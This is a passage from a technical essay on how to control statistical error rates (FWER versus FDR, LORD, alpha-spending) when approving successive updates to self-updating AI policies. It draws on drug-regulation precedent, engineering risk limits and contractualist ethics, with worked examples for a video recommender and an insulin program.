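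Researchers who tune machine learning models face a similar problem, because they test many settings and deploy only one. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each setting against a risk limit and controls the FWER across all the tests. With high probability, every setting that passes is safe, so users can pick any of them, even if they use the same data to choose. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts this with FDR control, a weaker guarantee that limits the average share of unreliable settings among those that pass but may let more pass. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) also uses FWER control to choose among deployment rules, because testing each rule separately does not protect the final choice.

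An FDR guarantee doesn't limit the risk from whichever approved policy the operator chooses. Suppose 5 of 100 approved policies are unsafe, and the operator deploys the one with the highest reward. Unsafe policies can get more reward by violating a safety limit, as CPO did in the Dejavu experiments. If an unsafe policy always has the highest reward, the operator always deploys an unsafe policy, even though the FDR is 5%.

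*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) identifies an exception: FDR control still holds for a subset of the discoveries if the user selects it independently of the p-values. An operator who measures reward and safety on the same episodes usually can't rely on this. The method in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) lets researchers choose among many possible sets of discoveries after seeing the data. For a set of one policy, the unsafe share is either 0% or 100%, so an FDR of 5% would mean a 5% chance that the policy is unsafe. However, the method applies to a finite list of hypotheses, and the paper leaves online testing to future work.

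*The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends FDR control for screening, where a list of 400 genes may contain about 20 false leads. But a patient receives only one policy, so they cannot average its errors over a list.

### Some users bear more risk than others

People served in different periods can face very different risks under the same lifetime FDR. If the 95 safe approvals of lifetime B come in the first year and the 5 unsafe ones in the second, the unsafe share of approvals is 0% in the first year and 100% in the second. More generally, *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) explains that when hypotheses come in groups, controlling the FDR over all discoveries together does not necessarily control the average share of errors per group.

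LORD makes this imbalance more likely because a run of successes can be followed by a string of errors, a problem called piggybacking. Ramdas and colleagues simulated it with 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. Decaying memory smoothed out much of the resulting rise in errors, with little loss of power.

The difference in risk can be large. With the LORD settings used earlier (α = 5%, W_0 = 2.5% and weights of 1/(j(j+1))), suppose the first 100 candidates are obviously safe, so all of them pass. The next 100 are exactly at the safety threshold and count as unsafe. The chance that at least one of these passes is 20%, compared with only 2.5% for a new system that starts with the same 100 unsafe candidates. No safe candidate arrives to replace an unsafe one, so users at the end of the sequence have a 20% chance of living under an unsafe policy. The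 FDR is only about 0.2%, because it also counts the 100 safe policies that nobody uses any more.

Alpha-spending shifts the risk towards early users. With the schedule α/(k(k+1)), the first test gets half the error budget, while tests 101 to 200 together get less than 0.5% of it. Later users face little risk from new approvals, but they may still live under an unsafe policy approved earlier, and they wait longer for improvements. A time window with equal test levels, as in the bad approval count, spreads the risk of new unsafe approvals most evenly.

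A policy that is safe on average may also harm a minority of the people it serves at any one time. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't balance errors across groups such as races or sexes, and that "all the errors may occur in one pathological bin".

An operator can instead require a candidate to pass a separate safety test for every group. Each test can use the full level α_k, because a candidate that is unsafe for one group still has to pass that group's test. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same argument to control several kinds of risk at once. The drawback is lower power. With ten groups and independent tests that each have 80% power, a candidate that is good for everyone passes all ten only 11% of the time.

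### Adding up expected harm

Which of these risks matters most is partly a moral question. One answer is to minimise total expected harm, counting everyone equally, whenever they are served. Suppose each safe approval does an amount of good b and each unsafe one an amount of harm h. The expected net benefit of a system's approvals is then

b·(E[R] − E[V]) − h·E[V]

This is positive when

E[V]/E[R] < b/(b + h)

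The left side is the modified FDR. With a limit of 5%, updates do more good than harm on average as long as an unsafe approval does less than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. This is a strong argument for controlling the unsafe share, because it weighs the harm from unsafe approvals against the benefits of safe ones, including benefits to people who would never know they had missed them.

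But a system that does more good than harm may still be using the wrong test level. Raising the level from 0.045% to 5% in the example above increases a safe candidate's chance of passing by 24 percentage points and an unsafe candidate's by 5. If half the candidates are unsafe, the higher level is better overall as long as h is less than 4.9 times b. If 90% are unsafe, h has to be less than about half of b for the higher level to be better.

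Anyone who wants to minimise total harm has little reason to control the FWER for its own sake, because the tenth unsafe approval matters as much as the first. The expected number of unsafe approvals, E[V], is a better measure of the harm, with the benefits counted separately. Lifetimes A and B, from the comparison of metrics, are equally bad by this measure.

However, an update can reduce total harm while placing a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose it lowers the risk of hospital admission by 1 in 10,000 for a million patients and raises it by 1 in 10 for 50 others. It would prevent about 100 admissions and cause about 5, so it would pass a test of the average even though the 50 patients would have a serious complaint.

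### Each person's claim against undue risk

Under *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, such complaints are weighed one at a time. A rule is unacceptable if anyone could reasonably reject it, given the burdens that the alternatives would place on other individuals. Small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large burden on one person. In the hospital example, each of the 50 patients objects to an added risk of 1 in 10, while nobody else would lose more than a 1 in 10,000 benefit.

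Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, on which a person's objection depends on the harm they might suffer multiplied by its probability, as judged before anyone knows the outcome. This view can permit risky activities that give everyone better prospects. It can also explain why users who face a 20% risk after LORD's run of successes have a complaint, since they don't benefit from the safe policies that earlier users had. A limit that applies on every date addresses this complaint better than controlling the FDR does. Controlling the FWER limits the chance of living under an unsafe policy on any date, and a time window with equal levels provides a weaker guarantee, which limits the chance of a new unsafe approval on any date.

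The ex ante view does not always favour a strict test, because the users it protects may also lose from delay. If everyone has the same chances of benefit and harm, the calculation gives the same result for each person as for the whole group, and the 5% level is better for everyone whenever h is less than 4.9 times b. This illustrates a concern in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) that a fully ex ante theory may recommend the same thing as adding up harms and benefits. The two approaches differ only when benefits and risks are unequally distributed, as they are for the 50 patients.

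Even then, the verdict may depend on what the operator knows. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. If nobody can tell which 50 patients the update will put at risk, each person's added risk is about 1 in 200,000, far less than the expected benefit. If a blood test could identify those patients, their objection to the update would be decisive, although it would cause the same number of admissions. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that problems with the ex ante view limit it to stylised cases that are rare outside philosophy.

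The *ex post* view is based on what happens to people. A patient injured by an unsafe policy suffers the whole injury, whatever its probability was beforehand, and the safety of 99 other approvals is no consolation. This is the most direct moral argument for controlling the FWER, because it gives priority to preventing the first injury. But almost any large programme will injure someone, so the view makes most public policy difficult to justify. Keeping the incumbent policy can also injure people, whose complaints may be just as serious.

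*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* takes one of the positions between these two. It proposes discounting complaints by objective risk but not by risk that reflects ignorance. This distinction could matter a great deal for policy updates, because an approved policy is already either safe or unsafe, and a 15% chance that it is unsafe reflects what the operator doesn't know. Patients under an unsafe policy could then object to the full risk it creates, with no discount for the operator's confidence in the test. However, when the operator chooses a test level, the future sample is still a matter of chance, which may justify some discount.

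Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice are owed compensation. If so, an operator who keeps the FWER below 5% may have acted permissibly and still owe compensation to patients whom an unsafe policy injures.

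### The people kept waiting

Delay also harms people, but they are harder to identify. If half the candidates are real improvements with a gain of 0.10, the 5% betting test approves its first improvement after 7 rounds on average. At a constant level of 0.045%, the first approval of an improvement takes 43 rounds on average. With one round a month, patients would spend about three more years under the worse policy. Alpha-spending would make them wait even longer, because its levels keep falling.

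In the simulation by Wu and colleagues with gains of this size, the lifetime limit blocked three quarters of the improvements people were waiting for and protected hardly anyone from a harmful update. With candidate updates like these, neither the total-harm view nor the ex ante view supports the stricter rule.

One reason to give less weight to delay is that causing harm seems worse than failing to help. An unsafe update makes people worse off, while a delay leaves them as they are. But this distinction is weak when the current policy is also the operator's. If the current insulin program causes frequent hypoglycemia, continuing to run it harms patients as surely as deploying a bad replacement would. The distinction is more convincing when the current policy is already good and its users accepted it knowing its risks. In that case, they also lose the least from the delays that strict FWER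 control causes.

Public health has a related conflict between helping the greatest number and helping those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not in all. When a policy is updated, the people most at risk may be those waiting for an improvement. A patient who has repeated severe hypoglycemia under the incumbent policy can have a stronger claim to a quick update than other patients have to a very strict test.

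None of the standard schedules accounts for that claim. LORD is most lenient after a series of improvements, when waiting usually does less harm, and strict after a long run of refusals, when people have waited longest. Alpha-spending becomes stricter with every attempt, even if the current policy is still harming people.

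## What do deployers and regulators need from the guarantee?

Someone has to set the error limit before any policy has gone wrong. A company that deploys a self-updating system wants the limit that leaves it and its users best off over the system's life. A regulator needs a limit that works for many companies, including those that would exploit a weak rule. Drug agencies and engineering authorities have dealt with similar problems for decades, and neither limits the FWER across everything it approves.

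### Strict within a trial, separate across drugs

Zinserling and Rufibach (2026) list four sources of repeated testing in clinical trials: several looks at the data, several outcomes, several patient populations and several treatments. Regulators are usually more lenient about comparing several treatments than about the other three.

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) asks a drug's maker to keep the chance of any false claim of benefit across all of a trial's primary and secondary outcomes at or below 2.5%. Similarly, Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, describes the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) draft guideline as requiring "study-wise" control of all confirmatory conclusions, meaning those that support approval.

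When a trial tests several drugs under a single plan, FDA generally does not recommend correcting for the number of drugs (*Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development*, revised draft, 2026). It reasons that each drug raises its own clinical question, which a separate trial would normally answer without any correction, and that the expected number of errors is the same whether the drugs are tested together or separately. It makes an exception for several doses or formulations of one drug, because those questions are closely related.

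Cui, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of Conditionality and Layering of Error Rates*, describe the result as two layers, with the FWER applied within each study and the expected number of errors applied across studies. If every study keeps its FWER at 5%, regulators will approve, on average, at most five of every 100 ineffective drugs studied, no matter how the studies depend on one another.

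Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, explain why the FWER cannot apply to both layers. The chance of at least one error across all FDA decisions is close to 100%. To reduce it to a few percent, the agency would have to reject almost every new treatment. They conclude that the correction should depend on how the tests inform decisions.

For a policy update, this reasoning supports controlling FWER over all the tests that could each justify the same approval, such as repeated looks at one candidate. The precedent is less clear across updates, because successive versions of a policy come from one developer and resemble doses of one drug, but each update also requires a separate decision, as a new drug does.

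The drug rule also depends on trials being expensive. A company with a worthless compound has little reason to pay for a trial with a 1 in 40 chance of success. A program that generates policies can propose a thousand candidates at almost no cost, and if all of them are unsafe, a test that wrongly approves 2.5% of unsafe candidates will approve about 25. Limiting the percentage of unsafe candidates that are approved therefore protects the public only if something else limits the number of candidates.

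### The dispute over platform trials

The closest medical counterpart to a self-updating system is the *platform trial*, in which treatments enter and leave over time and share a control group. A successful treatment can become the new control, much as an approved candidate becomes the incumbent. Robertson and Wason suggest online FDR control for platform trials that have no planned end. In their design, a treatment that passes must still succeed in a separate confirmatory trial, which can catch treatments that passed by mistake.

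*Online error control for platform trials* tested this idea in simulations with 5 to 20 treatments and an error limit of 2.5%. When no treatment worked and the analysis made no correction, the chance of at least one false success reached 40%. Online rules kept it at or below 2.5%, except for SAFFRON, at about 3%. When several treatments worked, the FWER often exceeded 2.5% under the FDR rules, which are not guaranteed to control it, but it stayed lower than under uncorrected testing.

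The study favours LOND for treatments tested one at a time. LOND uses the same levels as e-LOND but with p-values, and in this set-up it always approves at least as many treatments as Bonferroni. The study also applied the rules to seven results from STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that began in 2005, assuming at most 20 treatments.

| Rule, with a 2.5% limit | Treatments approved, out of seven | Level for the next treatment |
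|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 2.5% |
| SAFFRON | 1 | 0.41% |
| LOND | 1 | 0.25% |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 0.13% |
| ADDIS-spending | 1 | 0.05% |
| LORD | 0 | 0.01% |

LORD, which controls the FDR, was the strictest rule here and approved nothing even with a 10% limit. With so few tests, a regulator cannot tell how lenient a rule is from the metric it controls.

*Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, from November 2026, extends ADDIS-spending to trials that check each treatment several times. The extended method assumes that every unfinished treatment will use some of the error budget. If a treatment then stops with a clearly good or clearly poor result, later treatments get a higher significance level at their next check. In an example with three treatments and a 5% FWER limit, the significance levels start at 2.0%, 0.7% and 0.3%. If the first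 two treatments stop early with clear results, the third treatment's level rises to 2.0%.

In simulations of 15 treatments, with that number known in advance, the new method detected 51% of the effective treatments when a fifth of the treatments worked, while Bonferroni, adapted to repeated checks, detected 58%. When four fifths worked, the new method detected 65% and Bonferroni 59%. The new method also detected more when two fifths worked and the planners had allowed for more than about 20 treatments but tested only 15. This last result favours it for a system with an open-ended life. However, the proof that it controls the FWER assumes independent results, and a shared control group makes them dependent. The simulated FWER still stayed below 5% with the main settings, but it exceeded 5% with others.

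Cui and colleagues oppose FDR control in drug approval. If many platform trials each contained one drug that was certain to pass and one that did not work, regulators could approve ten of every 100 ineffective drugs, instead of five, while keeping the FDR at 5%. A company could also add a highly effective drug of little commercial value to its trial to improve the chance of approval for a weaker, more profitable one. The same weakness lets a software developer earn error budget with trivial updates.

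European regulators have not settled the question. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* proposed a paper on such trials that would cover false positives. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, responded by pointing to online methods and the case for controlling the FDR. According to Roes, EMA's work plan for 2025 to 2028 includes the platform-trial paper and an update of its general guideline on multiple testing.

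### Shared data make errors cluster

If the shared control group in a platform trial does badly by chance, every treatment looks better than it is. *Platform Trials* (2023) notes that sharing a control group makes several false successes more likely without changing their average number. The table shows the size of the effect for ten ineffective treatments, each tested at 5%, with equal numbers of patients in every group.

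| | Separate control groups | Shared control group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false successes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of three or more | 1.2% | 6.2% |

An operator who compares ten candidates with the same recorded episodes of the incumbent faces the risks in the last column. Sharing these episodes lowers the FWER but makes a cluster of errors about five times as likely. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to consider the probability of each possible number of errors when designing and interpreting a trial.

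Cui and colleagues recommend a further check once the results are in. If the control group's average is 1.5 standard errors below its true value, each ineffective treatment in this example has a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%. Sponsors can reduce the problem with a larger control group, which is easier to get for a policy than for a drug because the incumbent policy produces new data every day. Using four times as many episodes for the incumbent as for each candidate would cut the correlation between tests from 0.5 to 0.2.

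### Limits per hour and per year

Engineers usually limit how often harm happens. For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration asks that each type of system failure that could destroy the aircraft have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, so regulators set a target of one per ten million hours for all system failures together and divided it among an assumed hundred types of failure. The arithmetic is the same as splitting an error budget equally, but this budget covers accidents per hour and starts again every hour.

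IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also uses hourly rates for equipment in continuous operation. Its lowest safety level allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours, and its highest allows between one and ten per billion. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial activity should not expose any individual member of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and treats an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

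These limits count events because harm grows with use. A flawed design does far less damage in one hour of flight than in a million. Accidents also appear in service records, whereas an operator seldom learns whether an approved policy was unsafe. And rates from different hazards add up, so an authority can divide a total limit among many suppliers.

A deployer can convert unsafe approvals into a rate of this kind:

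added risk per person per year = unsafe approvals per year × years each stays in use × added yearly risk while it is in use

Suppose a system approves an unsafe policy once every 20 years on average, and each one adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death while it is in use. If each unsafe policy stays in use for five years, the average added risk is 1 in 4,000 per year, which is above the British limit. The added risk falls to 1 in 40,000 if the operator removes each unsafe policy after six months, and to about 1 in a million if the operator does so after a week, but the FWER is the same in all three cases.

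Very low failure rates are hard to prove by testing. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per billion hours, an operator would need about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft makers rely instead on the known failure rates of parts and on backup systems. A learned policy has no parts with known failure rates, so its operator can usually prove only much weaker limits before deployment and must rely more on detecting problems afterwards.

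### Should the error rate depend on the stakes?

In *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (2016), the economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov criticise fixed error rates because a conventional test limits the probability of each kind of mistake without accounting for how serious each mistake is. They judge a decision rule by its expected loss compared with always choosing the better treatment, and look for trial sizes that keep that loss small in every possible case.

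A 5% test can be very lopsided by this standard, as in the earlier example with 512 observations. If the candidate is better than the incumbent by 0.10, even the best test rejects it 27% of the time. If it is worse by 0.10, the test passes it about once in 20,000 times. The expected loss from rejecting the good candidate is thus more than 5,000 times the expected loss from approving the bad one. Adopting whichever policy scored higher would lead to each mistake about 1.2% of the time.

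That rule would suit a one-off choice in which harm and missed benefit matter equally. It suits a stream of candidates less well, because it approves nearly half of those very slightly worse than the incumbent, and a generator can produce any number of such candidates.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of each disease to find the test level that minimises expected harm to patients, counting both useless treatments and missed cures. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best level was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. These results depend on an estimate of how many candidate drugs work and on the weight given to each kind of harm, so a regulator would have to defend those choices in public. But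 using a single level for every disease also implies a choice of weights, even if the regulator never states it.

### The deployer's calculation

For a deployer, the two costs to compare are:

loss from an unsafe approval = harm per person per day × people exposed × days until rollback

gain from an improvement = benefit per person per day × people served × days of remaining use

Rollback (returning to the previous policy) limits how long a mistake lasts, while a real improvement can keep its value for as long as later policies build on it.

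Suppose a system tests 100 candidates, with 512 observations for each. Half are improvements of 0.10, and the other half are exactly at the safety threshold, which counts as unsafe. A strict rule divides a 5% FWER limit equally among the tests, so it tests each candidate at 0.05%. A looser rule tests each candidate at 1%. The looser rule's levels add up to 1, and it approves about 24 candidates, so the ratio of the summed levels to approvals, which LORD limits to 5%, is about 4%.

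| | Strict rule, 0.05% per test | Looser rule, 1% per test |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements approved | 7.6 | 23.7 |
| Expected unsafe approvals | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one unsafe approval | 2.5% | 39% |

The looser rule gains about 16 improvements for every extra 0.475 unsafe approvals, so it is better on average as long as an unsafe approval does less than 34 times as much harm as an improvement does good. If every approved policy reaches all users at once, the number of users doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies both the harm and the good.

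In the first case, a video recommender serves 10 million people for a year. An improvement is worth a tenth of a cent per user per day and lasts six months on average, for a total of $1.8 million. An unsafe policy costs one cent per user per day. The operator checks the results daily and can roll back the same day, so a mistake costs $100,000. That is about a twentieth of the value of one improvement, far below the break-even point of 34 times that value.

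In the second case, an insulin program serves 10,000 patients for ten years. An improvement prevents one case of permanent kidney damage per year and stays useful for five years on average. An unsafe policy causes 300 extra cases per year. The operator can restore the old policy, but doing so does not reverse the damage already caused.

The table shows the average advantage of the looser rule for different delays before rollback.

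| Time until rollback | Recommender | Insulin program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $29 million | 80 fewer cases |
| 1 month | $28 million | 69 fewer cases |
| 6 months | $21 million | 9 fewer cases |
| 1 year | Longer than the average remaining life | 62 more cases |

The recommender should use the looser rule, a limit on the unsafe share, however long detection takes. For the insulin program, that rule leads to fewer injuries overall than FWER control only if the operator can detect the damage within about seven months. If detection takes longer, FWER control leads to fewer injuries.

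### How robust is the flip?

The recommender's result depends on the assumption that its harms are mild. If an unsafe policy cost each user 10 cents a day, for example by promoting scams, the strict rule would be better whenever detection took more than two months. Daily rollback would still protect users, but only from harms that show up in daily data.

The time needed to detect a bad update depends on how quickly outcomes arrive and how long harm takes to appear. Suppose a policy's outcomes are scored +1 or −1, and a bad update lowers the average by 0.01. An alarm with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power needs about 62,000 outcomes to detect the drop. A service with a million outcomes a day collects them in an hour and a half, while a clinic with 100 a day needs 20 months. If the harm is kidney damage that takes a year to appear, detection takes at least a year, however many outcomes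 are collected each day.

The alarm should also be more sensitive than the approval test. Benda calls it "counterproductive" to adjust for multiple tests when they are meant to flag possible harm, since the adjustment makes real harm easier to miss. A false alarm causes some delay, while a missed alarm leaves an unsafe policy in place. An operator can therefore combine a strict standard for approval with a low threshold for rollback.

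The share of unsafe candidates matters as much as detection time. If 90 of the 100 candidates were unsafe, the break-even point for the two fixed levels would fall from 34 to about 4, and the insulin program would reverse its preference at three weeks. LORD would partly correct for this automatically, because with so few approvals to replenish its budget, it could sustain an average level of only about 0.1%.

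An unsafe approval may also end the program. If regulators withdrew the insulin program halfway through its ten years, patients would lose the improvements already made and those still to come, which would have prevented about 89 cases under the looser rule. Including this loss moves the flip from seven months to about three. The more likely a single unsafe approval is to end the program, the stronger the case for the FWER.

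A policy that causes 300 injuries a year would probably score well below the safety threshold and pass the test less than 1% of the time. This favours the looser rule. But a test that lasts a few weeks cannot detect damage that takes a year to appear, so it has to use an early sign such as blood sugar. If that sign does not reflect the damage, a harmful policy can pass as easily as a good one, so the stated test level gives no protection.

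### Combining guarantees

A deployer can use different metrics for different kinds of harm, for example by controlling the FWER for severe harms, such as deaths or permanent injuries, and the modified FDR for ordinary losses of performance. The deployer then runs two tests on each candidate and deploys it only if it passes both. Alpha-spending on the severe-harm test is enough to limit the chance of any severe mistake. The performance test can follow LORD, provided that LORD adds to its budget only when a candidate passes both tests.

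This prevents a long series of small improvements from offsetting a lethal mistake. Like separate tests for each group of users, it reduces power. Severe harms are also rare, so it takes many episodes to rule them out. To show at the 5% level that they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, a candidate needs about 3,000 episodes without a severe harm. At the strict rule's level of 0.05%, it needs about 7,600.

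Niehaus and colleagues point out that requiring two successes makes some errors very unlikely. A drug with no effect on either of two independent outcomes passes both tests only 0.06% of the time if each is run at the 2.5% level. Testing each at 15.8% would raise that chance to 2.5% and increase power. The FDA rejects higher levels when both outcomes are essential, and its reasoning also applies to safety. A candidate that clearly improves performance but causes severe harm would pass the performance test almost every time, so its chance of approval would be nearly 15.8%.

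A cap on the level of any single test addresses a different weakness. Cui and colleagues show that a company could exploit even a limit on the expected number of errors. If it were allowed an average level of 5% across four drugs, it could test its valuable drug at 17% and three worthless ones at 1% each. Cui and colleagues would therefore hold every study to the same limit. For policies, a cap would stop SAFFRON from raising its level towards 50% after a run of easy approvals. The accounting of LORD and SAFFRON would remain valid because it uses the levels actually applied. Lowering a test's level from 5% to 1% takes about 60% more data to keep 80% power, but the cap requires no extra data while the rule's own level is below it.

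Exceedance control adds protection against clusters of errors. With the looser rule above, more than 10% of approvals would be unsafe only if at least three out of about 24 were. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is about 1.4%, so the rule already meets a 5% limit on exceedance. If the tests share data, the chance can be several times higher, and the operator may have to collect more data on the incumbent or lower the test levels. The operator also needs a model of how the tests depend on one another, which is harder to verify than a list of test levels. The first approvals, made before exceedance control begins, need a separate guarantee.

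Staged deployment can change the choice of metric. Suppose the insulin program uses the looser rule but gives each approved policy to only 10% of patients for the first year. An unsafe policy then injures about 30 people instead of 300 before the damage appears. Improvements reach most patients a year late, so each prevents about four cases instead of five. On average, this plan prevents about 52 more cases than the strict rule with immediate deployment. Without staging, the looser rule led to 62 more cases than the strict one. The staged plan resembles the platform trial that Robertson and Wason describe, in which FDR control decides which treatments go on to a confirmatory trial.

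The advantage depends on whether the first group is large enough to reveal the harm and whether the operator waits the full year. This approach also places the risk on the patients who go first, who would need to know this and agree to it.
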